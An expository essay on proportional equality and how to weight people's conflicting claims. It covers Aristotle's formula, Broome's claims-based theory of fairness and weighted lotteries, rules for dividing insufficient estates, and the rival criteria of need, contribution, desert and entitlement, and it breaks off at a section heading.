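# Weighting people's preferences when they conflict: proportional shares and the dispute over what justifies them

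## What equal treatment in proportion means

Proportional equality is the principle that people's shares should be proportional to how much they have of some relevant quality. Someone with twice as much of the quality gets twice the share, and if everyone has the same amount, the shares are equal. The principle applies to money, medicine and public office, and also to influence. When people want different things and only one can happen, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count. A legislature does this when it gives every voter one vote, and an AI company does it, sometimes without much thought, when it trains a model on a particular group's ratings.

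Few people object to the principle as stated, but people disagree about which quality is relevant. Some defend need, contribution, desert, knowledge or what a person stands to lose, while others hold that none of these differences should count. Aristotle recorded an early version of this dispute in the fourth century BC, and philosophers still use his framing.

### The formula

The source is the third chapter of Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a treatise on character and conduct. A just division, on his account, involves at least four terms: two persons and two shares. Call the persons A and B and their shares C and D. The division is just when

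A : B = C : D

A and B have to stand for how much of the relevant quality each person has, since people themselves are not numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) states explicitly that if two people have the quality in amounts X and Y, they are due the good in amounts X′ and Y′ such that X/Y = X′/Y′.

The formula can be rearranged as C/A = D/B. Proportional treatment is equal in that each person gets the same amount of the good per unit of the quality. With more than two people, each person's fraction of the good equals that person's fraction of the total amount of the quality.

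Aristotle says quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal shares, so an even split can be unjust.

The formula also demands more than the slogan "treat equals equally", though people often confuse the two. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide an estate that is too small to pay every claim in full. If the estate is 100 and the claims are 50 and 100, division in proportion to the claims pays about 33 and 67. A rival rule, constrained equal awards, makes the payments as equal as possible without paying anyone more than they claim, so it pays 50 and 50. The paper adds a family of compromise rules, which first pay everyone a floor and then divide the rest in proportion to what remains of each claim. A floor of 25 gives 37.5 and 62.5. All these rules treat equals equally,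 because they give identical awards to people with identical claims, but they differ in how far apart they set the shares of people with unequal claims. Proportional division therefore needs its own defence, even when nobody disputes the claims.

Dividing shares in proportion to need also requires knowing how many times needier one person is than another, because knowing only who is needier doesn't determine their shares. Where several qualities matter at once, someone has to convert them into a single total.

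### Four parties, four kinds of worth

Aristotle remarks that everyone agrees a just division follows worth of some kind, but they disagree about what counts as worth. Democrats mean free birth, supporters of oligarchy mean wealth, others mean noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy mean virtue. The proportional formula cannot determine anyone's share until someone specifies which quality to measure.

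Knoll (2016), in *The Meaning of Distributive Justice for Aristotle's Theory of Constitutions*, reconstructs the parties' arguments from Aristotle's texts. The main thing the parties were dividing was political office. The rich pointed out that they paid more tax, owned more of the land and kept their contracts more reliably. The well-born held that good families tend to produce better people. The democrats replied that all male citizens were born free, so all were equal.

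Aristotle complains in his *Politics* that the rich think being unequal in wealth makes people unequal in everything, while the democrats think being equal in free birth makes them equal in everything. He concedes that wealth would be the right measure if the state were an investment club, since someone who paid in one mina (a Greek sum of money) should not draw the same share of a hundred minae as the person who paid in the other ninety-nine. But he thinks a state exists for the sake of a good life, so the larger share should go to those who contribute most to that.

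The democrats' criterion is free citizenship, which a person either has or lacks, whereas wealth, virtue and noble birth come in degrees, as Knoll observes. Its value in the formula is therefore either one or zero, so every citizen gets the same share, and slaves and foreigners get nothing. This is still proportional equality, though it looks like plain equality, and the contentious part is who is excluded.

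### The flute argument

In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks "equality or inequality of what?" and argues that only some qualities justify a larger share. If every kind of superiority earned a larger share of office, then height and complexion would too, which he considers absurd. He gives the example of distributing flutes among players. If the players are equally skilled, the better-born should not get better flutes, because they will not play any better on them. The best flute should go to the best player, even if he is ugly and of low birth, and even if birth and beauty are greater goods than flute-playing.

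So a quality is relevant only if it bears on the good that people are sharing. In Aristotle's example, speed supports a claim to a prize in an athletic contest but not to political office. He also argues that if any advantage could support a claim to any good, all advantages would have to be comparable, so that enough height would outweigh some amount of virtue. He thinks no such comparison is possible.

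The test eliminates some candidates but leaves more than one. Aristotle accepts that a state needs free people, taxpayers, justice and courage, so several of the rival claims to office pass, and he decides between them by appealing to what a state is for. The flute case is easy because everybody knows what a flute is for. *What Is Fairness?* (2022), a paper on machine-learning systems that make decisions about people, makes the same point. It argues that people have infinitely many qualities and are never equal in all of them, so calling two people equal for a task is a normative choice about which qualities matter for it.

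### Two partners and 12,000

Suppose two business partners, Ada and Ben, have 12,000 to divide. Ben put in twice as much as Ada, and Ada needs twice as much as Ben.

| Criterion | Ratio, Ada to Ben | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1:2 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Need | 2:1 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Equality | 1:1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The first two ratios have three parts, each worth 4,000. In the last row, only being a partner matters, and Ada and Ben are equally partners. All three divisions satisfy Aristotle's formula, so the formula is no reason to choose one over the others.

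The flute test doesn't help much here either, because money can serve almost any purpose. Contribution is relevant if the payment is meant to reward what people put in, while need is relevant if it is meant to keep both partners solvent. Ada and Ben will probably disagree about the payment's purpose too.

Aristotle discusses a similar case between two unequal friends in Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The more useful friend wants the friendship to work like a business, where those who invest more take more of the profit. The needy one answers that good friends help people in need. Aristotle says both are right and each should get more, but of different things. The benefactor should get more honour and the needy friend more money. This works well when there are two goods to hand out and each party will accept the one offered, but Ada and Ben have only one good to divide, and Ben may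 not accept honour in place of 4,000.

They could combine the criteria, but they would have to decide how much each one counts. If contribution and need count equally, both partners get 6,000. This matches the equal split only by coincidence. If Ada needed the money three times as badly as Ben, she would get 6,500 under the combined rule but still 6,000 under the equal split. With their original needs, if contribution counts for three quarters, Ada gets 5,000 and Ben 7,000. Someone then has to justify the three quarters, and Aristotle's remark about height and virtue suggests there may be no common scale for doing so.

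In 1982 the law professor Peter Westen argued that the rule that likes should get like treatment has no content until someone brings in outside values to determine who is alike, and that it adds nothing once those values are in place. He wanted lawyers to drop the language of equality altogether. It is hard to dispute that the rule needs outside values, as Aristotle's list of parties already shows. But Westen goes too far in dismissing equality, because without some principle of equality Ben could take 8,000 and offer no reason. On the stronger reading of the principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, anyone who treats two people differently owes those affected a justification based on objective features of the situation, though the principle leaves open which features count.

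### Wanting, gaining and being owed

Arguments about weighting people often slide between several ideas that Ada and Ben can help to keep apart.

A preference is a person's ranking of the options, or how strongly the person favours one over another. An interest is what makes a person's life go better or worse, whether or not they want it. A person can therefore want something that does not serve their interests, as Ben may if he longs for a boat he will never use. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because others owe it to that person in particular. The philosopher John Broome bases a theory of fairness on such claims. Ben's neighbour has an interest in receiving 1,000 from the partnership but no claim to it, and Ada might have a claim to money she would rather not take.

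A person's stake in a choice between two options is how much the choice affects their interests. Suppose one option gives Ada 8,000 and Ben 4,000, and the other gives Ada 4,000 and Ben 8,000. Each stands to gain or lose 4,000, but Ada has the larger stake because the money determines whether she keeps her flat, while Ben would only have a smaller boat without it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. They say that caring intensely about an issue is not enough to earn someone extra power, so Ben would not be entitled to more just because he felt strongly about the boat.

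A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they take part in it. Ada's children are stakeholders in the split. A weight is the number by which a method of collective choice multiplies a person's preference or vote before combining it with the others. A person has standing if their weight is above zero. If only partners vote, the children have no standing, though they may have more at stake than Ben.

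Deciding who has standing is separate from deciding how much weight each person has, and a criterion that suits one decision may not suit the other. *Aristotle on Political Participation* finds two stages of roughly this kind in the *Politics*. In the first, anyone with the capacity for political life gets citizenship, however much of that capacity they have. Contribution to the city matters only at the second stage.

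### Shares of a good, of the say and of the outcomes

So far Ada and Ben have been dividing money, but they could also divide the votes on what the firm does. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a criterion that weights each person's vote on a decision in proportion to how much it affects her interests, relative to how much it affects everyone else's. If Ada's stake is double Ben's, she casts two votes and he casts one.

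A third thing they could share is the outcomes, meaning how often decisions go each person's way. A share of the say doesn't guarantee any share of the outcomes. If Ada has two votes and Ben has one, Ada wins every disagreement under majority rule. Over nine disagreements, Ben has a third of the votes each time but never gets his way, whereas a proportional share of the outcomes would give him three. Even when everyone has an equal vote, a bloc of 60 per cent that always votes together can defeat the other 40 per cent every time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that people who equate democracy with majority rule cannot explain the inequality such persistent minorities face, because they overlook the power that comes from numbers.

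Aristotle had less reason to separate the division of goods from the division of a say in decisions. An office in a Greek city brought its holder both honour and power over other people, so dividing offices meant dividing both. The difference matters for Ada and Ben because Ada's need is a reason to pay her more of the 12,000, but not obviously a reason to let her choose the firm's suppliers.

### Unequal weight and unequal worth

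Giving Ada two votes seems to imply that she matters more than Ben. For much of history, unequal shares of power did imply that some people mattered more than others. Aristotle wrote that a man of outstanding virtue would be like a god among men, and that the rest should gladly obey him. The modern view that every person has the same moral worth came much later than the formula of equal treatment in proportion.

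People can receive unequal shares and still be regarded as equals. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals, with the same concern and respect, from giving them equal treatment, which means the same share of something. A doctor can spend an hour with one patient and five minutes with the next while respecting both equally.

Philosophers disagree about whether votes work like a doctor's time. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that people with unequal votes can still stand as equals when their stakes are unequal. Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson both think that equal citizens must have an equal say. Their worry has some force because a vote gives people power over others in a way that an hour with a doctor does not. It is strongest when the same people get extra weight in every decision. If Ada has two votes on the matters that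 affect her most, and Ben has two on the matters that affect him most, the same rule covers them both and neither is the other's superior. But if Ada has two votes on everything because of who her parents were, it is hard to see what the extra weight expresses apart from rank.

### Disputes that better records can settle

Suppose Ada and Ben agree to divide by contribution, and Ada then finds invoices showing that the true ratio is 3:5, not 1:2. Her share rises from 4,000 to 4,500. Invoices can resolve a dispute like this one about measurement, but not a dispute about whether contribution is the right criterion.

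A dispute about the criterion can look like a dispute about facts. If Ben put in capital and Ada put in hours, they can't settle how much Ada contributed until they agree on what counts as a contribution.

Aristotle gives two reasons why the rich and the poor never agreed about who was equal to whom. People are bad judges in their own case, and each side mistakes a partial idea of justice for the whole of it. An outside arbitrator with no money at stake solves the first problem, but she would still have to choose between contribution and need before calculating anyone's share.

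## Claims and how strong they are

An arbitrator choosing between Ada's need and Ben's contribution could start by asking what the partnership owes each of them. John Broome built a theory of fairness on that question, mainly in papers from 1984 and 1990. Tomlin, who criticises the theory in *On Fairness and Claims* (2012), describes it as perhaps the best known theory of fairness. Broome leaves open what makes a claim strong. He mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources but doesn't rank them. His theory explains how what people should receive depends on the strength of their claims.

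### From claims to shares

Broome's first premise is that claims differ from other reasons for giving someone a good. A hospital may have a reason to treat a surgeon before a retired clerk, because the surgeon will go on to save other patients, but it doesn't owe the surgeon that priority.

The second premise concerns conflicts between claims. With most reasons, people add up each side and act on the heavier total. Broome thinks that doing only this with claims ignores that they belong to separate people, since whoever is on the lighter side gets nothing. He concludes that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, though he warns against taking "proportion" too precisely. Equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and weaker claims require some.

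Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes this as a formula. Let Sᵢ be the strength of person i's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P be the number of useful parts in the good. Then

share of person i = Sᵢ / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) × P

If Ada's claim on the 12,000 is three times as strong as Ben's, she gets 9,000 and he gets 3,000. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same result as 0.6 and 0.2.

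Broome's third premise is that fairness is one value among several, and the others can outweigh it. Suppose a doctor can save either one patient or two others, and all three have equally strong claims. Whichever side she saves, she treats equal claims unequally. The only perfectly fair course is to let all three die, and she obviously shouldn't do that. Broome accepts this. If a rescuer can save either five people or one, he thinks the rescuer should save the five (Segal 2004, *Fair Bias*). Yet tossing a coin would be fairer on his own theory (Lazenby 2014, *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*). *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome 1994) discusses the same conflict in medical rationing, using the example of an Oregon plan and its treatment of disabilities.

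Applying the theory also requires knowing what each person has a claim to. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller considers young and old patients who need the same scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patients have the stronger claim. If they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference.

### When only one person can have the good

A hospital can't divide a donor heart in the ratio 3:1, so Broome instead proposes a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Sharadin's formula also covers this case. P is 1 for a single indivisible good, and claims in the ratio 3:1 give chances of 75% and 25%.

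Broome's main argument for the theory also rests on lotteries, because he thinks no rival explains their value as well. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a heart and would benefit equally from it. If only the total benefit matters, the surgeon may as well give it to whoever is nearer, since tossing a coin has the same expected benefit. Yet many people think the toss is fairer. On Broome's account, the toss treats the patients equally in one respect, because they have the same chance, and unequally in another, because only one gets the heart. It is therefore fairer than choosing a patient without a toss, but less fair than giving the heart to neither.

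Giving the heart to neither person would be a terrible waste, but people sometimes prefer that kind of solution. In Piller's example, two children who can't agree on a Sunday outing may both prefer staying at home to a draw that their sibling might win.

Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries make no sense when claims are very unequal. One person needs a medicine to save her life, and another needs it to save his little finger. Even if a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, it's hard to see why she should run a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying for the sake of his finger.

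Piller shares Hooker's verdict and thinks Broome can accept it too. If the claims stand at 51 to 49, giving the good directly to the stronger claimant takes away the other person's 49% chance, while the lottery risks only a slightly worse result, so Piller thinks the lottery is fairer. At 90 to 10, a direct award takes away only a 10% chance, while the lottery might give the good to someone whose claim is a ninth as strong, so Piller thinks the lottery is less fair. He points out that Broome himself recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

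This deals with the finger case, but it makes the theory less useful. When one claim is three times as strong as the other, the formula still gives chances of 75% and 25%. Someone then has to judge whether it's worse to take away the 25% chance or to run a 25% risk that the much weaker claim wins, and Broome has no rule for that comparison. If Piller is right, the formula is reliable mainly when the chances it gives are close to those of a coin toss.

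"In proportion" can also be read in more than one way when the good is a chance. Segal, an economist, measures each person's claim by how much they would gain. Suppose two people would gain 30 and 15 from the same good. If their chances are proportional to their claims, at two thirds and one third, their expected gains are 20 and 5. That ratio is 4:1 rather than 2:1, because the stronger claimant has both a better chance and more to gain. To make the expected gains proportional to the claims, at 15 and 7.5, the distributor would have to toss a fair coin.

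A society would choose the first lottery if it maximised the sum of the square roots of people's expected gains, and the second if it maximised their product. Segal prefers the square roots, partly because of a rescue case. A boat can make one trip, either to the north end of an island, where there are 100 people, or to the south end, where there are 50. Under the product rule, it goes north with probability two thirds whether it has 50 seats or 100. Segal thinks this is wrong because any seats above 50 would be empty on a trip south. Under the square-root rule, the probability of going north rises from two thirds with 50 seats to four fifths with 100.

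### What a chance does for the loser

If a patient with a 25% chance of getting a heart loses the draw, it isn't obvious that the chance did anything to satisfy her claim. Tim Henning denies that it did, because he sees no relevant sense in which a chance of getting something can substitute for getting it. Piller replies that Broome doesn't need a chance to be a substitute. If two people have equal claims and the surgeon gives only one of them a chance, the other has a complaint about unequal treatment, whether or not a chance is worth having for its own sake.

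Lazenby's objection is subtler. He grants that a chance is a sort of satisfaction, and thinks this explains why someone who had a chance in an earlier lottery seems to have a weaker claim to a chance in the next one than someone who had none. But he ranks fairness in chances strictly below fairness in outcomes, so no gain from holding a lottery can make up for a less fair outcome. On that ranking, a claim of strength 51 should beat a claim of strength 49 without a lottery, and lotteries are useful only for breaking ties.

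Broome finds this implausible. If two people are equally needy, each should have an even chance of the food, and he can't believe that one of them should lose that chance entirely by becoming very slightly less needy. Piller finds the argument persuasive but admits that it won't convince anyone who doesn't already see it as unfair to give the food outright to the needier person. Lazenby's ranking looks harder to apply when people can only estimate the strength of claims, because a difference between 51 and 49 may be an error. But Broome's case for lotteries doesn't depend on such errors, since he thinks an expert who understood fairness would still hold one.

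### How much stronger an arm is than a finger

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that it's almost impossible to calculate the odds for a weighted lottery. In their example, Ann will die without a medicine and Bryant will lose a finger. Ann's claim is much stronger, but it's unclear whether it is fifty or five thousand times as strong. If Bryant is replaced by Charles, who will lose an arm, the weaker side's chance should go up, but nobody knows by how much. Since fairness can't require the impossible, they conclude that it doesn't require weighted lotteries.

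Sharadin answers that their objection would also rule out dividing money proportionally, which even critics of the lottery usually want to keep. Proportional shares of a divisible good depend on the same strengths, so they can't be worked out either if nobody can measure those strengths. He also notes that the formula uses only the ratios between strengths. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, their claims are equal, and nobody has to know how strong either claim is in absolute terms.

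His main reply is that a requirement can be correct even if people lack the information to meet it. He compares it with Bayes's rule, which governs how a rational person revises a belief given new evidence. Following the rule exactly requires knowing precisely how confident you were beforehand, which hardly anyone does. That isn't an objection to the rule, and people can use rough approximations to it.

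If pressed for a figure in the case of the arm and the finger, Piller would put the stronger claim somewhere between 75% and 98% of the total. He suggests drawing a number at random from such a range and using it to run the lottery. The procedure would work, but the range is so wide that the person whose finger is at stake could have a one-in-four chance or a one-in-fifty chance.

Sharadin successfully defends the principle, but the defense may not help a hospital that has to set a lottery's odds now. Giving the good to the strongest claimant only requires a ranking, and people can often rank claims they can't measure. Sharadin anticipates this objection and replies that nobody would accept winner-takes-all for money, so every plausible theory needs a measure of strength somewhere. That's right about money, but a hospital that only allocates hearts could use a ranking instead. The difficulty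 of measuring strength therefore counts somewhat against lotteries in particular.

### Paying nobody

In *Fairness between competing claims*, Ben Saunders argues that it's a mistake to restrict fairness to how well people's claims are satisfied relative to each other. Under that restriction, a debtor who pays neither of two creditors treats them fairly, which Saunders and Hooker both reject. Saunders imagines owing £20 to one friend and £10 to another, and thinks it would be unfair to keep or burn the money he promised them.

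Broome does think the debtor should pay. He holds that every claim creates two requirements, one to satisfy it and one to satisfy it in proportion to its strength, and he calls only the second "fairness". Piller defends this by arguing that some complaints are purely comparative. Suppose a lecturer secretly marks every essay by rolling dice. All the students have a grievance. If he then reads one essay properly and gives it a poor mark, its author has a further complaint, because the dice might have given it a better one. Piller also tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat at a Columbia University protest in 1968. Morgenbesser reportedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten.

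Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give examples where the disagreement has greater consequences. So far it looks largely verbal, since both sides want the debtor to pay. In one of their examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. On a purely comparative view, paying them 5 and 15 is as fair as paying them 10 and 30. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness also has an absolute side, which rules out the smaller payments, and they give it priority over proportion.

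Now suppose Romeo has 80, enough to pay both men in full, and Abram needs his money twice as badly as Benvolio. Romeo is obliged to care about their needs, so Abram's claim is twice as strong. Strict proportion then requires Romeo to satisfy Abram's claim to twice the extent of Benvolio's. Abram can't receive more than 100% of his claim, so Benvolio could get at most half of the 60 he is owed, and Romeo would keep 30. Wintein and Heilmann call this absurd and say Romeo should pay both debts in full.

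Broome can reach the same result by letting the requirement to satisfy claims outweigh fairness. But he would then have to say that Romeo is still being a little unfair to Abram, who has received every coin Romeo owed him. That is hard to believe. This case is a better argument for an absolute side to fairness than the burnt money, because here nobody has a plausible comparative complaint.

### A claim to fairness itself

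Tomlin argues in *On Fairness and Claims* that if fairness is only the proportional satisfaction of claims, then nobody can have a claim to fair treatment, and unfair treatment doesn't wrong anyone. He discusses a divorced father who takes his older daughter to the zoo but not his younger daughter or the girl next door. The younger daughter seems to have a grievance that the neighbour's daughter lacks, even if neither had a claim to a trip in the first place. This difference can be explained only if the younger daughter has a claim either to what her sister gets or to fair treatment.

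Broome has written that unfairness harms the person whose claim isn't fully met, since a claim is a duty owed to that person in particular. This account fits unpaid creditors, who have claims before anyone compares them. It doesn't obviously fit the younger daughter. A defender of the account could say that parents owe their children equal attention, including outings. The daughter would then have a claim, but it would rest on a principle of equality that Broome's formula assumes but doesn't provide.

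In *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin also objects that Broome's account of fairness can't guide anyone in distributing the claims themselves. When people found a club, for example, nobody yet has a claim to one vote or to two. If Tomlin is right, the founders need some other reason to think that people should have a say, and how much of a say, before they can apply the proportional formula.

### Four ways to share 60

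Piller admits that Broome's step from equal claims to unequal ones isn't conclusive, because proportion is only one of several rules that treat equal claims equally. *How to be fairer* (Heilmann and Wintein, 2015) argues that Benjamin Curtis's proportional method does not follow from a general principle of fairness.

Suppose a bankrupt customer owes Ada 30 and Ben 70 and has only 60 left. The 30 and 70 are the amounts of their claims, which Wintein and Heilmann distinguish from the claims' strengths. A claim's amount is what it would take to satisfy it completely. Its strength is how much reason there is to satisfy it compared with another person's claim. The customer promised to repay them both, so their claims are equally strong, although Ben's is larger. If Ada and Ben had instead produced 20 together, with Ben working three days a week and Ada one, each would have a claim to part of that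 20, and Ben's would be three times as strong.

| Rule | Ada gets | Ben gets | What the rule equalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 18 | 42 | The fraction of each claim paid, here 60% |
| Equal awards, up to the claim | 30 | 30 | The amount each person receives |
| Equal losses | 10 | 50 | The amount each person goes without, here 20 |
| Contested garment | 15 | 45 | What each gets of the disputed part, here 15 |

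The last rule comes from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary. Two people hold a garment. One claims all of it, and the other claims half. The second person concedes the other half, and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. In the customer's case, Ada claims only 30 of the 60, so she concedes the other 30 to Ben. Ben claims more than 60, so he concedes nothing. They split the disputed 30 equally, which gives Ada 15 and Ben 45 in total.

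Broome's theory leads to the proportional rule here, on the usual assumption that the satisfaction of a claim is the fraction of it that is paid. Equal awards would satisfy all of Ada's claim but only 43% of Ben's. But Ada could argue that equal treatment means giving them the same amount of money, and Ben could argue that it means leaving them with the same loss.

The proportional rule seems right for ordinary loans, where every pound lent has the same standing. It also leaves nobody able to gain by rearranging the debts. If Ben splits his loan with a cousin so that each of them is owed 35, the two together still get 42. Under equal awards, Ada, Ben and the cousin would get 20 each, so Ben's side would go from 30 to 40. Under equal losses, the split would cost Ben's side almost 7, so small lenders would have a reason to merge.

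The equal awards rule suits food in a shortage, because a person who asks for 70 loaves isn't necessarily hungrier than one who asks for 30, and the first few loaves matter most to both. The rule suits loans badly, because Ada gets all her money back while Ben bears the entire loss.

The equal-losses rule makes more sense when people share a burden they could all bear equally well, such as a cut to budgets everyone had expected to receive in full. But it can leave small claimants with nothing. If the customer had only 20 left, Ben would get all of it and Ada none, which conflicts with Broome's view that equally strong claims require equal satisfaction.

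The contested-garment rule fits disputes over who owns something, where each party may accept that part of it belongs to the other. It also limits the reward for exaggeration. If Ben claimed 700 and nobody could check, the proportional rule would give him more than 57 of the 60. The contested-garment rule would still give him 45, because it treats any claim above 60 as a claim to all 60. With 20 available, the contested-garment rule gives the same result as equal awards, 10 each for Ada and Ben. With 90 available, it gives the same result as equal losses, 25 for Ada and 65 for Ben.

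If the two claims also differ in strength, Wintein and Heilmann start by multiplying each amount by its strength and dividing in proportion to the results. Suppose Ada's need makes her claim twice as strong as Ben's. Her 30 then counts as 60 against his 70, so she gets about 27.7 of the 60 available, or 92% of her claim, and he gets about 32.3, or 46% of his. With 70 to share, the same calculation would give Ada more than the 30 she claims, so they would give her exactly 30 and Ben the remaining 40.

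## Need, contribution, desert and the other rival criteria

Broome's formula turns the strengths of people's claims into shares, but it does not determine those strengths. Philosophers mostly judge them by what people need, what they contributed, what they deserve, what they already own, or which of their own choices led to their situation. Each criterion gives the obviously right answer in some cases but one that is hard to defend in others.

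### Need

A person needs something, in the sense used here, if going without it would seriously harm them, whether or not they want it. A diabetic who hates injections, for example, still needs insulin.

The best-known argument for distributing a good by need comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Idea of Equality*. He calls it "a necessary truth" that ill health is the proper ground for distributing medical care. In many societies, though, sick people must also have money to get treatment, so the rich receive it and the poor with the same need do not. Williams calls this irrational because need, which is the reason for providing care, no longer determines who receives it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), his argument assumes that the reasons for distributing a good should reflect the reasons for providing it.

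The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected that premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His example, summarised in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024), is a barber who cuts hair for the conversation or the income. Nobody thinks the barber must first serve the customers who most need a haircut, and Nozick saw no reason why a doctor must first serve the sickest. He also complained that Williams ignored the people who supply the care. The notes for another Pomona course, *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, reply that Williams was discussing how to distribute care rationally and never denied that someone has to supply it. A government could pay doctors their usual fees to treat the sickest. Nozick would object to the taxes, but that objection concerns who owns the money rather than the purpose of medicine.

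The barber example is still a problem for Williams. Haircuts are for people with long hair just as medicine is for people who are ill, so if a good's purpose determined who should get it, both would be distributed by need. Pomona College's notes separate a broad thesis, that goods in general should be distributed according to their purposes, from a narrow one about particular goods such as health care. Williams can drop the broad thesis and say that illness, unlike long hair, ruins lives. But then the seriousness of the harm is what justifies distributing medicine by need, and the "necessary truth" about medicine adds little.

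Need is hardest to apply as a criterion when the neediest person would benefit least. Suppose a hospital ward can either give its sickest patient one extra comfortable hour a day or spend the same money curing ten people who are less ill. If the money is divided in proportion to need, the sickest patient gets the largest share. Defining need as only what would help a person, as a defender might, doesn't change this, because the extra hour would help her. Someone has to weigh how badly off she is against how much good the money would do, and the concept of need doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

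### Contribution

A person's contribution is what they added to what people are dividing. If Ben's work produced two thirds of the profit, there would be much less to divide without him, and an equal split gives Ada part of what he produced. Many people find this argument persuasive. According to *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), when the economist James Konow asked students in Los Angeles to divide the earnings of two other people, the students mostly paid in proportion to performance.

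Contributions are hard to separate when people produce something together. Suppose a surgeon and an anaesthetist earn 1,000 for an operation that neither could do alone. If either leaves, they lose the whole 1,000, so each can truthfully claim to have added 1,000, and the two claims total 2,000. One solution is to average what each person adds over the orders in which they could have joined. The surgeon adds nothing if she joins first and 1,000 if she joins second, so her average is 500, and the same is true of the anaesthetist. The shares now add up to 1,000, but the surgeon might object that they don't reflect her longer training.

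Prices cause a different problem, because output and market value can imply different shares. Suppose Ada and Ben each make 100 chairs, and Ada's style comes into fashion, so hers sell for 30 each and his for 10. They should split the 4,000 equally if contribution means output, but Ada should get 3,000 if it means market value. Yusof and Sartor, economists at the University of Zurich, studied how people judge this kind of luck in experiments where random matching with buyers who wanted particular skills made some workers richer than others. American participants accepted this inequality more readily than inequality from pure chance, although the workers controlled neither. Results in France and China were in the same direction.

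A defender of market value can reply that the price reflects how useful the chairs were to other people, and that making a hundred chairs nobody wants contributes little. That's fair, but it means that Ada's extra 1,000 comes from her customers' tastes and not from anything she did better than Ben. Dividing by contribution also leaves nothing for people who can't produce anything, such as small children, so its defenders usually meet basic needs first and divide only the remainder by contribution.

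### Desert and undeserved talents

A person deserves a good if something creditable about them or their conduct makes it fitting for them to have it. Desert differs from contribution. A farmer who works hard all year and loses the crop to hail has contributed nothing but may still deserve something. Desert also differs from entitlement under the rules, since a runner who led until a dog tripped her may deserve the medal that the rules give to someone else. Desert is attractive as a criterion because it depends on what people do with their lives. If a nurse studies every evening for a qualification while her colleague watches television, it seems wrong to ignore that when only one of them can be promoted.

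John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their native talents any more than they deserve the family they were born into, and that even the character that lets someone work hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. He still accepted inequalities that make the worst-off group better off than it would otherwise be. On his view, a surgeon may keep the salary that fair institutions promised her, but she can't claim that she deserved it independently of those institutions.

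Critics often read this as a short argument that nobody deserves the rewards of a talent, because a person would have to deserve the talent itself, and nobody does. Nozick denied that deserving the rewards requires deserving the talent, saying that the foundations of desert needn't themselves be deserved "all the way down". He seems right. Every achievement depends at some point on something unearned, such as being alive, so if those foundations had to be deserved, nobody would deserve anything.

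His reply does not refute a weaker argument. If Ada and Ben try equally hard and Ben earns more only because of a gift for numbers, the *difference* between their incomes comes from something neither of them earned. Both may still deserve a reward for their effort. Williams made a related point with an imaginary society that opens its warrior class to anyone who wins a contest of strength. Wealthy families still provide almost all the warriors, because the poor are undernourished. The wealthy insist that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor. Williams finds this cynical, since the society could feed everyone, and then asks whether the same reasoning should extend to genetic differences.

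*The Talent Paradox* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary Americans accept inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after allowing for how far they think people control each. A follow-up experiment suggests this may be because they think people who use a talent own what it produces, even if they never chose the talent. This doesn't refute Rawls, but it suggests that many people who defend high earnings are thinking about ownership rather than desert.

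### Entitlement and the case against patterns

Nozick's own theory centres on ownership. A person is entitled to a thing if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it voluntarily transferred it to them. A third principle covers the repair of past injustices. Nozick called a theory "patterned" if it distributes goods according to some quality of persons, such as need or merit. He rejected all such theories, so he objects to the proportional formula itself as a rule for society.

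Nozick's argument starts from any distribution the reader considers just. Wilt Chamberlain, the basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch, and he ends the season with 250,000 dollars and a much larger share than anyone else. Nozick argues that if the starting point was just, the result is too, because everyone was entitled to their 25 cents and chose to hand it over. To maintain the original pattern, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

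The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people who never bought a ticket, including the fans' children, also have to live with the power that a very rich man acquires. A yearly tax would limit the inequality without banning any games. Nozick's view that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour is plausible only if people own their full pre-tax earnings, which his opponents deny.

The owner of the only waterhole in a desert is the hard case for entitlement. Nozick agreed that he can't charge travellers whatever he likes, because owning something must not leave others worse off than if nobody had owned it. He thought a chemist who invents a drug and refuses to sell it is different, since she takes away nothing that others would have had. The distinction is consistent, though patients who die without the drug need it as much as the travellers need water. Nozick also accepted that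 past injustices might be bad enough to justify a more extensive state for a while, and few existing fortunes have a history that would pass his test. The theory also can't help Tomlin's club founders, since nobody owns the votes yet.

### Responsibility for one's choices

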